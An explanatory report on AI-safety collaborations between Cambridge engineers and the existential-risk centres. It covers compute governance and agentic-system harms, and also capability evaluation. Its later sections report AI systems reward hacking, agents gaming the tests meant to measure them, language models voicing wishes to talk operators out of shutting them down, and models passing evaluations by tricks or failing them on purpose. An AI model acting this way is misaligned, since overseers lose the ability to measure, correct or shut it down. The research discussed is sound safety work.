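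The funding note in the article rules this out. The EPSRC grant was Weller's Turing AI Fellowship, and he was the only author to report Leverhulme money, which reached him through CFI. Avin was funded by the Isaac Newton Trust and a Templeton charity, Belfield by the Casey and Family Foundation, and David Krueger by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Both grants in the repository therefore came through Weller, an engineer, and the link they show between Engineering and CFI is his appointment, which was already five years old.

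### Why chips are easier to govern than software

The 2020 report had noted, in an appendix on arms control, that a chip can do only a limited number of operations per second and that inspectors can count chips, whereas anyone can copy code for almost nothing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is a long report built on this observation.

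They started from the fact that the most capable AI models take enormous amounts of computing power to train. The amount used for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A government that can see and influence who has that much computing power can therefore see and influence who can build the most advanced AI.

Large collections of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs an industrial building with permits and a power line. The report cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But satellite images can't show what the chips are doing, and a data centre full of AI chips looks much like one that hosts websites.

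Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. A cloud company can cut off a customer in seconds, but nobody can cut off access to an algorithm once it is public. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Two people also can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time, though a million can use the same published paper.

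Finally, officials can count chips and look up their speed, which they can't do with the talent of a research team. The supply chain makes all of this easier, because a rule that binds three companies can reach nearly everyone. When the report came out, only ASML, a Dutch company, made the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the ones used in data centres.

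The report compared chips with uranium, which is also hard to produce, useful for good and bad purposes, and subject to inspection. It also noted the comparison's limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so a radiation detector at a port won't find them. More seriously, a trained model is a file, so someone who steals or downloads it can skip the expensive training, while someone who steals the design of a nuclear weapon still needs the uranium.

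### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues described three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. They didn't agree on which specific policies, if any, were desirable, and presented many as sketches.

Visibility means knowing who is developing what. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer buys, for billing. A government could require them to identify and report customers above some threshold. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Other options were an international registry of advanced chips, and chips that keep encrypted logs so that a company could prove how much computing it had done without revealing its code.

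The authors wrote that buying enough computing power to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would cost at least $100 million, but their own assumptions imply about $520 million. A chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second would need about 94 million hours at 30% utilisation to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and they assumed a price of $5.60 an hour. Their $100 million figure matches the cost of the 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations estimated for GPT-4, the model they used in the calculation. Correcting the error strengthens their point that no university lab would come near the threshold by accident.

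Allocation means changing who gets computing power. Governments already did this by buying supercomputers for researchers and by banning sales of the best chips to China. The report also describes much more ambitious schemes. In one, a government or group of governments would buy most of the world's advanced chips at market prices and release them at a rate society could cope with, a little like a central bank managing the money supply. In another, countries would jointly fund an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

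Enforcement means stopping people who break the rules. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so one proposal is for manufacturers to let each chip communicate at full speed with a small authorised group and only slowly with any others. The owner could still run small jobs but couldn't join the chips into a supercomputer. In another proposal, a small processor inside the chip would hold a digital certificate that serves as a licence. The regulator would renew the certificate from time to time, and the chip would slow down or stop if it expired.

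The second idea would put an off switch in some of the world's most important computers, and anyone who gained control of the switch could use it. The authors acknowledged this security risk and cited "Who Controls the off Switch?", a 2010 paper on smart electricity grids by Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the Computer Laboratory, and Shailendra Fuloria. No one from the laboratory was an author on this report or the one on malicious use.

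### Objections and replies

Algorithms improve, so a given ability takes less computing power every year. If the requirement halves annually, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need about 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years, and a rule with a fixed threshold will no longer cover it. Sastry and colleagues argued that the same improvements also help the leading companies, which will keep using the most computing power and building the most capable models. Regulators can watch those few companies to learn what is coming and prepare defences in advance.

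This works if the main danger comes from the most advanced models. It works less well if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is no safer because a better one exists. The paper partly acknowledged this, describing computing rules as a way to influence when an ability spreads and noting that small specialised models could escape the rules entirely. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train.

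Recent evidence strengthens the objection. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate performance to computing power, data and model size, would suggest a slowdown. Better methods probably explain part of the acceleration, and counting chips does not detect them.

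"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposed limiting the risk to privacy by exempting consumer hardware and small-scale use from monitoring. It estimated that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. The remaining risk is mostly to companies, because a government office holding their commercial secrets would be a target for spies. The distinction between consumer and data-centre hardware may also become less clear if people learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips.

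The most serious worry is the concentration of power. Critics including Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard feared that governments or favoured companies would use control over computing to entrench themselves. Sastry and colleagues cited these critics, agreed that the risk was real, and proposed legal limits on what regulators can demand, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and yearly reviews of the thresholds. These safeguards are sensible, but they depend on the good behaviour of the state they are meant to restrain.

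Events in 2026 partly support the critics. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The controls applied to models, not chips, but officials had turned an existing power to a new purpose at short notice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models, the opposite of the public reporting the authors had in mind.

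### What governments and companies have adopted

Several of the 2020 recommendations are now common practice. Developers use red teams, and government institutes test the developers' models. The Partnership on AI set up a public database of AI incidents, and the United States and Britain created national programmes to give researchers computing power. The European Union adopted its AI law in 2024.

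The record on reporting computing power is more mixed. President Biden's order, which set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, was already in force when the 2024 report came out, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 order instead called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. This is closer to an audit than to a count of operations, because officials can examine the model itself.

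Control over chips has gone furthest. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad, and the 2024 report listed such cloud access among the ways around the restrictions. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this workaround. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It relies on the property the report called excludability, since a data centre that wants the chips has to accept conditions on who uses them.

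The rule may have a large effect. Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. The rule also gives China another reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually weaken the whole approach, as Sastry and colleagues had warned. Their boldest ideas, such as the chip reserve and the joint laboratory, remain proposals.

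It is unclear how much influence the reports had, and it would be hard to find a law that exists because of them. Red teams and incident databases came from computer security and aviation, and the United States had introduced its first chip controls sixteen months before the 2024 report appeared. The reports were useful because they collected ideas already in circulation, worked them out in more detail and presented them to officials.

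### International projects with Cambridge members

The 2024 report had 19 authors, listed in roughly descending order of contribution. Four were at Cambridge. Belfield, now listed under CFI, was third and one of three corresponding authors. Avin (CSER) was 16th, Weller ("Uni. of Cambridge") 17th, and Diane Coyle last. Coyle, an economist at the university's Bennett Institute, belonged to neither a technical department nor one of the two centres. The report cites her work in its argument that a publicly funded AI laboratory could change how private companies compete, so she may have helped with the economics. Five authors came from OpenAI and four from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

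Ten of the 19 had also co-written the 2020 report. There was clearly a stable group, but it was spread across OpenAI, Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal, and its members seem to have come together through AI policy rather than through their universities. Avin and Belfield were central to it, and were two of the 2020 report's five leaders. Weller was a regular member who played a substantial part in the *Science* article but a small one in the two long reports, which would probably have been much the same without him.

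The two long reports are best seen as international projects that several Cambridge people joined and two helped to lead. All three works meet the definition of a joint paper, but only the *Science* article is good evidence that Engineering and CSER worked closely together, though eight of its twelve authors were based elsewhere. Weller, from Engineering, was an author of all three. The only other Cambridge engineer on any of the author lists, David Krueger, had joined the project before he came to Cambridge.

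## 2021 to 2024: an alignment group in Engineering and the paper on agentic systems

Krueger joined CBL in 2021 after graduate studies in Montreal and started a research group on deep learning, alignment and AI safety. His University of Cambridge page said he was interested in any work that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI systems, including work outside machine learning such as AI governance. Ghahramani and Weller had brought other concerns to CFI, but Krueger's arrival meant that an engineering group now shared a stated purpose with CSER.

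The ARM Fund's *David Krueger* lists a $200,000 grant in February 2021 for computing resources, and notes that the lab seemed to have fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state of the art. By the time of the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger was supervising seven doctoral students. He said he had no grand research agenda, but had hired people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, and wanted to "see what happens". A student could therefore work with someone at CSER, but the group's plan did not require it.

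Krueger was interested in governance because he was pessimistic about technical work. He doubted that anyone would solve alignment well enough to rule out extinction, so he thought people would have to be able to agree not to build or release some systems. Making a system safer often makes it perform worse. For example, a company can make an AI assistant safer by having it ask permission before every step, but customers may prefer a rival's assistant that acts without asking. Krueger expected such trade-offs to remain however good the research became, and thought most of the risk came from how companies would handle them.

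In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger wrote that technical research was "unlikely to play a decisive" role. He expected most good work on governance to be highly interdisciplinary and wanted to help promote it. By his reasoning, he needed colleagues like those at CSER more than most engineers did.

### The affiliation with CSER

The affiliation seems to have involved little formal work. CSER's *David Krueger* page lists one related publication, the 2023 paper on agentic systems. It also lists him as a research affiliate at Mila and at Russell's centre in Berkeley, the same title he has at CSER. Neither this page nor his CBL page mentions a doctoral student, grant or event series shared with CSER.

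Krueger may well have given talks at the centre or advised its staff, since academics often leave such things out of short biographies. A joint grant should have been easier to find, but the 2023 paper's acknowledgements don't list CSER as a funder, and Krueger's funding for the 2021 article in *Science* came from Open Philanthropy. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* shows that he kept the CSER affiliation after he took a post at the University of Montreal, so it can't have required him to be in Cambridge.

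The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists at least one other person affiliated with both CSER and Krueger's lab: Fazl Barez, who worked on safety and interpretability. His main job was at Oxford, so a paper he wrote with either group would not by itself be a collaboration between the two.

Krueger did some of his governance work through other organisations. In 2023 he was a research director at the Frontier AI Taskforce, a British government body, where he helped develop methods for evaluating AI systems, according to his interview with the University of Cambridge. Working directly for the government meant he had less need of Cambridge's policy centres. In 2024 he joined the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit, as he disclosed in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a policy paper that first appeared in 2023.

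### Four characteristics of agentic systems

The publication on Krueger's CSER page, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), is about AI systems that act with less and less human direction. Chan and colleagues wanted researchers to anticipate the harms from such systems before companies deployed them widely. They wrote the paper for a Chicago conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, whose community mostly studied harms that algorithms were already causing.

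They described four characteristics that, in their view, make a system more agentic, particularly in combination, rather than trying to define what is and isn't an agent. Their example was a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, chooses and reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic to find the papers and compile the review. OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, could already do some of this.

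Broken down by characteristic, the two systems compare roughly as follows.

| Characteristic | Degree to which the system ... | Search engine | Agent that writes the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how | Low: the user chooses the queries and papers | High: the user supplies only a topic |
| Directness of impact | affects the world without a person mediating or intervening | Low: it returns links, and the user does the rest | Higher: it opens pages and writes the text, but a person still decides how to use the review |
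| Goal-directedness | acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular quantifiable objective | Moderate: it ranks pages by estimated relevance | High, if its developers trained it to get good ratings for its reviews |
| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead | Low: it treats most queries separately | High: what it reads first affects what it looks for next |

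If the agent's developers trained it on readers' ratings, and readers preferred reviews with a clear conclusion, the agent might learn to favour papers that agree with each other. Each choice would influence its next search, so a slight preference at the start could produce a very one-sided review. The user would get a tidy document and have no easy way of knowing which papers were missing. A search engine with the same bias would do less damage, because the user could still try other queries and notice the disagreement. If the agent could also publish the review without anyone reading it first, the mistake would reach other people before anyone could catch it.

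Agency in this sense is different from autonomy. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they stay in the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues described them as autonomous but lacking agency. They borrowed the idea of delegation from principal-agent theory in economics, where a principal gives an agent a task without saying how to do it, and the two have different incentives and information. They did not discuss whether machines are conscious.

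The four characteristics of agency have no weights, so they can't always show which of two systems is more agentic. A trading program that acts directly but looks only a second ahead can't be ranked against an adviser that plans years ahead but never acts. This is a problem for the regulation that Chan and colleagues suggested, in which society might agree on a threshold of agency and bar systems above it from sectors such as energy, finance and criminal justice. A regulator could set a separate limit for each characteristic, but would need a reliable way to measure all four. Chan and colleagues recommended developing such measures, and pointed to existing work on planning and goal-directedness as a starting point.

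### The expected harms

Chan and colleagues gave several reasons to expect more agentic systems. Such systems need less human labour and can find solutions that their designers would have missed. Armies may want them for fear that a rival will gain an advantage from faster decisions. Researchers want the prestige of building them, and few regulations restricted their development in 2023. Some agency might also emerge without anyone intending it, as language models got better at reasoning through a series of steps.

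The first group of harms is systemic and delayed. Decisions that each look trivial may together do lasting damage. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. This example supports the claim that algorithms can cause diffuse harm better than the claim that agency makes the harm worse, since the software only recommended rents, which landlords could reject. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning are a better example of the effect of agency. A system designed to maximise a user's engagement over months can increase it by changing what the user wants, whereas changing the user's wants would do much less to improve a system that predicts only the next click.

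The second is collective disempowerment. People as a whole might gradually lose power as one organisation after another handed decisions to AI because it was convenient, with none considering the risk to society large enough to stop. Citizens might also lose the ability to find out why a decision was made, which the philosopher Seth Lazar regards as a condition of legitimate authority. An explanation of one decision does not help much if the system made it as part of a plan lasting years.

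Alternatively, power might concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", the developers, executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms. Scaling up a model is a fairly reliable way to make it more agentic, and large companies can best afford to do it. More agentic systems would also let those companies extend their products to tasks that software could not do before, such as running a business.

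Chan and colleagues called the last group "harms yet to be identified", and described two behaviours that might cause them. One is reward hacking. A program trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. The same behaviour could be disastrous in a system that manages hospital beds or investments. Krueger had already worked on the theory of this problem. One paper he contributed to showed that arbitrarily small errors in a reward function could make it unsafe to optimise, and another showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one.

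The other behaviour is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful for many different aims, such as getting money or avoiding being switched off. Ethan Perez and others found in experiments that more reinforcement learning could make language models more likely to express a wish for wealth or to try to persuade an operator not to shut them down. Chan and colleagues warned against reading too much into this, because a model that expresses a goal may never act on it.

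The 2023 paper on agentic systems did not claim that systems much more agentic than those already in development were coming soon. As of late 2026, AI agents do a large part of the ordinary work at the leading AI companies, including much of the programming. The paper's warning about reward hacking has held up well, since researchers have repeatedly caught agents gaming the tests meant to measure their work.

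### Whether the word "agent" excuses developers

Many researchers who study fairness and accountability dislike calling software an agent. If people say a lending system "decided" to reject an applicant, the bank and its engineers may seem less to blame. Some critics call AI agency a myth because the idea hides the people who designed the system and the often badly paid workers who prepared its data.

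Chan and colleagues agreed with nearly all of this but drew the opposite conclusion. They separated agency from responsibility. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone, even though the employee is an agent, and a company can likewise be responsible for its software. They also wanted to look beyond individual blame to the economic incentives and company cultures that lead developers to release systems too early.

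They also kept the word because much of the literature on accountability was written as if designers control what their systems do, with algorithms described as instructions fed to a computer. With machine learning, designers often choose an objective and a training method without knowing what behaviour will result. The authors argued that people who think software cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to it.

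The reply is convincing conceptually, since delegating a task doesn't normally end one's responsibility for it. The comparison with hiring is weaker, because negligent hiring usually requires that the employer knew, or should have known, that the person was unsuitable. A developer could answer that nobody foresaw what the system would do, and unforeseen behaviour is the paper's subject. A rule that makes employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong, would suit the paper's purpose better.

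The paper cites a survey on fictional AI robots whose respondents mostly held the developers responsible and did not regard the robots as moral agents. This is mildly reassuring about how the public reacts to the word, but people may judge a fictional robot differently from a bank's software that has just turned them down.

### Who wrote the paper

Of the 22 authors, 14 gave the University of Cambridge as their affiliation, but only John Burden named one of the two centres, CSER. He was a senior research associate there, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. Krueger and Weller were based in Engineering, so the paper counts as joint by the definition used here.

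The marks beside the names show that Burden's part was limited. Three authors are marked as major contributors to the project's direction and framing: Alan Chan of Mila, Tegan Maharaj of the University of Toronto, and Krueger. Eleven are marked as major contributors to the writing, seven of them at Cambridge: Alva Markelius, Chris Pang, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Lauro Langosco, Zhonghao He and Yawen Duan. Ten authors have neither mark, including Burden, Weller, Umang Bhatt and Konstantinos Voudouris. These ten are listed in random order, so Burden's fifteenth place doesn't indicate how much he did.

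The paper does not give a department or centre for Voudouris, Bhatt or Markelius. They were probably not employed at CSER, since none of them is on its early 2025 list of current and former staff, but they may have been at CFI. If Voudouris or Bhatt was there, the balance of the work would change little, since neither has a mark. Markelius's affiliation matters more, because if her main job or studies were at CFI, one of the seven main Cambridge writers came from a centre. Otherwise the centres' known share is Burden's contribution and some comments from Avin, whom the authors thank.

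A little money also came from CFI, which helped to fund Weller. The project had a stronger connection with Canada, where seven of the eight authors from outside Cambridge worked. Five of them were in Montreal, where Krueger had trained. The project looks like a collaboration between his old colleagues and a group of Cambridge researchers, joined by a member of CSER's staff.

The paper's subject was nevertheless close to CSER's interests. In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had asked people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI to learn from each other, and Chan and colleagues did this more concretely than most. They discussed both systems that resist being switched off and problems with rents, hiring and the power of technology companies, and presented the paper to an audience that knew far more about the latter.

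### The survey of language model safety and other joint work

A much larger joint paper came out of Krueger's group a year later. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) described 18 unsolved problems and listed more than 200 research questions, each about the size of a doctoral thesis. Usman Anwar, one of Krueger's students, conceived and led the project in the second year of his doctorate, according to his and Krueger's announcement, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment*.

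The survey separates alignment from safety. A model is aligned if it is "trying" to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. A medical chatbot is aligned but unsafe if it tries to give the correct dose but lacks the knowledge to do so. Assurance covers any way of providing evidence that a system is aligned or safe, from tests of its behaviour to records of how the developer built it. This resembles the concern with checkable claims in the 2020 report by Brundage, Avin and others.

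Of the 18 problems, seven concern the scientific understanding of language models and six concern the methods for building and deploying them. The other five are sociotechnical: choosing which values to encode, misuse, untrustworthy systems, economic disruption and governance. Anwar and colleagues classed 13 of the 18 as fully technical and acknowledged this as a limitation. The governance problem includes 34 of the 214 numbered questions.

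Some of those questions need both kinds of expertise. If an auditor approves a model and the developer updates it a month later, the old evidence may no longer apply. Repeating the whole audit would be expensive, so engineers would need a cheaper way to show that the model is still safe. Someone would also have to make sure that companies with products built on the model knew about the change. The survey also proposes that technical researchers look for loopholes in rules on computing power, such as disguising a training run as another computation.

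Six of the 42 authors gave Cambridge as their affiliation. Anwar and Krueger were in Engineering and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the centres, so this is another joint paper. The title page gives no unit for Giulio Corsi, Samuel Albanie or Lauro Langosco. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Corsi and 14 others are marked as having an advisory role. That label covers a wide range of work, since Krueger has it too and he supervised the student who ran the project.

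Ó hÉigeartaigh most likely advised on governance, since that part of the survey cites a 2023 paper of his for the point that safety standards written by companies should become legally binding. But others marked as advisers also had relevant expertise, including Markus Anderljung and Alan Chan, both by then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Lilian Edwards of Newcastle University. José Hernández-Orallo has the clearest credit for the survey of anyone connected to CSER, as one of 14 authors marked as major contributors. He is a research affiliate of CSER but worked in Valencia, so his contribution does not count as Cambridge's.

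Krueger and Anwar warned in their announcement that the AI safety community tends to fixate on technical problems. They also wrote that the survey did not focus on existential safety, although they saw a growing overlap. The largest project to include both Krueger's group and staff from the centres therefore mostly set aside existential safety, the purpose they shared. That was probably sensible, because the survey was meant to attract new doctoral students from ordinary machine learning, and talk of extinction would have put many of them off.

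CBL also took part in a smaller collaboration, in which Krueger was not an author. *Future of compute review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2022) was evidence submitted to a British government review of the country's needs for computing power. Its five authors were Jess Whittlestone, who had left the centres for a think tank, Avin of CSER, Katherine Collins of CBL and two people from Anthropic. Collins also co-wrote the agentic-systems paper. Because the submission has so few authors, it is better evidence than either of the longer papers that an engineer and a CSER researcher worked together, though it has no note on who wrote what.

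Staff at the centres also wrote about alignment without Cambridge's engineers. In December 2023 *Safeguarding the safeguards*, by Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, advised governments and other public-interest institutions to support alignment research that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Guest and Aird were connected with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Nobody from Krueger's group was an author, although the group did alignment research a short walk from CSER. Ó hÉigeartaigh was named as a co-author of the group's survey four months later.

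## 2016 to 2026: research on testing AI inside the two centres

Since it opened in 2016, CFI has had its own researchers who measure what AI systems can do, in a programme called Kinds of Intelligence. They have worked far more with psychologists in Cambridge and computer scientists in Valencia than with CBL, and some of them have written with CSER's policy researchers for years.

### The Kinds of Intelligence programme

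The programme compares the minds of people, other animals and machines. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*, its long-term aim is to map the range of possible intelligences, partly to better predict the arrival of general AI and assess its risks. An early staff list from Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy of Science has ten names. Marta Halina directed the programme and two postdoctoral researchers worked on it in Cambridge. The others included a Cambridge psychologist and academics from Imperial College, Berkeley and Valencia. Google DeepMind was an industry partner, but nobody on the list came from Cambridge's Department of Engineering or Computer Laboratory.

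Six people did much of the work on testing.

| Person | Post at the centres | Main job or second base elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Halina | First programme director, later senior research fellow at CFI | History and Philosophy of Science, Cambridge |
| Lucy Cheke | Associate fellow at CFI | Psychology, Cambridge |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Early programme member, now CFI's director of research | Technical University of Valencia, on partial leave |
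| John Burden | Senior research associate at CSER, later programme co-director at CFI | None listed |
| Konstantinos Voudouris | Research assistant and student fellow at CFI | None listed |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Researcher at CFI | None listed |

Burden has worked at both centres. The Centre for Science and Policy lists him at CSER alongside policy researchers such as Haydn Belfield, and he now runs the CFI programme with the philosopher Henry Shevlin. Voudouris's position at CFI makes it more likely that he also represented the centres on the 2023 agentic-systems paper, though he had no major part in it.

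The Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the early work. From 2021 to 2023, DARPA funded RECOG-AI, a project on better ways to measure the abilities of AI systems. Halina's programme also led to a project on creativity in animals and machines, based in her department and CFI according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Creative intelligence*.

### Tests from animal psychology

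A psychologist can't ask a crow what it understands, but she can let it watch food roll behind a screen and see whether it looks for it there. If it does, it may have object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Or it may simply have smelled the food, so she changes the set-up until only one explanation is left.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) adapted such experiments for AI. At the time some AI agents had reached superhuman scores on particular problems, but researchers mostly tested them on tasks identical or very similar to those used in training. The environment is a simulated arena where an agent must find a reward, often by getting round walls or over ramps. In a competition that year, the Animal-AI Olympics, entrants trained agents on tasks they designed themselves, and the organisers ran the agents on tests the entrants had not seen. Halina,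 Cheke and Hernández-Orallo wrote the paper on the competition with three others, including Murray Shanahan and Matthew Crosby of Imperial.

The tests covered ten categories of animal cognition. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing because even the best entries did significantly worse than a human child in all but three categories: food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. A later version, described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), has 900 tasks, and its developers used them to test Dreamer-v3, then one of the best agents that learn by trial and error.

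Scores by category are more informative than one overall score, but a low score in a category can still have several causes. An agent that fails to fetch food from behind a wall may lack object permanence, may have forgotten which wall the food is behind, or may be unable to steer round the wall.

### Inferring abilities from a pattern of results

Suppose that two agents each need navigation and memory to find food. Agent A has a navigation ability of 4 and a memory ability of 2, and agent B has the reverse. Each task makes a demand on both abilities, measured on the same scale. If *a* is the ability and *d* the demand, let the chance of coping with that demand be

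*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−2(*a* − *d*)</sup>),

which is 50% when ability and demand are equal. An agent has to cope with both demands, so its chance of success is the product of the two.

| Task | Navigation demand | Memory demand | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food nearby, briefly hidden | 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Food far away, briefly hidden | 3 | 1 | 78% | 12% |
| Food nearby, hidden for a long time | 1 | 3 | 12% | 78% |
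| Food far away, hidden for a long time | 3 | 3 | 10% | 10% |
| **Average of the four** | | | **47%** | **47%** |
| New task: food far away, in full view | 3 | 0 | 86% | 12% |

On the new task, A would nearly always succeed and B would nearly always fail, although their averages alone suggest that each would succeed about half the time. An evaluator can work this out from the first four rows without knowing the agents' abilities in advance. A copes with distance but fails when food is hidden for a long time, even nearby, so its memory must be the problem.

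Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, automated this reasoning for harder cases. They first describe each task's demands, such as how small and far away the reward is. They then specify how demands and abilities combine, multiplying when an agent needs both abilities, as above, and adding when one can make up for the other. They also allow for biases, such as a tendency to turn left, and for unreliability. Starting from almost no assumptions about the agent, a program estimates which ability levels would best explain its successes and failures, with a margin of error for each. The researchers use those levels to predict results on new tasks.

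They tried this on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics, using 69 simple tasks from the competition. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the inferred abilities predicted results on a held-back fifth of the tasks better than the average score did. The average is already a good guess for an agent that nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

Nobody knew the true abilities of those entrants, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. Half the team invented 30 simulated agents with known strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on a set of object-permanence tasks. The other half had to work out what each agent was like. They described about 75% correctly and did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness, such as trouble with ramps.

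They failed to spot the "fraudsters", agents that had no object permanence but followed a rule that imitates it, such as going to the place where they last saw the food. The method credits a system with an ability when that ability explains its results, so a system that passes the same tests with a trick is credited too, unless someone has thought of the trick and designed a task to expose it. The method also treats failure as inability, so a model that failed on purpose would look weaker than it is. A regulator who relied on such a profile would need to worry about both tricks and deliberate failure.

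There was also a practical obstacle, because an expert had to describe the demands of every task and write a new model for each subject. This was feasible for an arena with ramps and walls, but hardly feasible for language models, which people use for almost anything.

### General scales for language models

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* by having one language model rate the questions put to others. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, a year after an earlier version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

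They wrote a guide for rating any question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate percentage measures how hard it is to guess the answer, and is 75% for a question with four options.

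The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10<sup>*l*−1</sup> can answer a question at level *l*, which means one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. All five raters co-wrote the study, so outsiders with only the written guide might agree less.

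Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the questions. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher, plotted the success rate at each level and fitted a curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Meta's largest model scored 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

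Such profiles can explain why a model seems to reason well on one benchmark and hardly at all on another. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. The model's ability was 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5.

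Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to judge the benchmarks. They expected a good benchmark to have questions at a wide range of levels for the ability it was supposed to test, and at low levels for every other ability. None of the 20 met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that met their standard was attention, the ability to find the right details in a text. A health regulator who took GPT-4o's score of 88% on MedCalcBench as proof of skill in medical arithmetic would be badly misled.

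Larger models had more knowledge, and those trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics. They also did better on questions about what other people think, which is more surprising, though only about 300 questions tested this.

### How well the ratings predicted success

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two programs that used the question's text instead. One used numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was an eight-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for the task.

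The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the better ones. Discrimination is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figure in brackets is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

| Questions to predict | Ratings | Word meanings | Fine-tuned language model |
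|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (1.1) | 0.805 (3.2) | 0.840 (4.3) |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.810 (2.2) | 0.740 (4.7) | 0.788 (7.5) |

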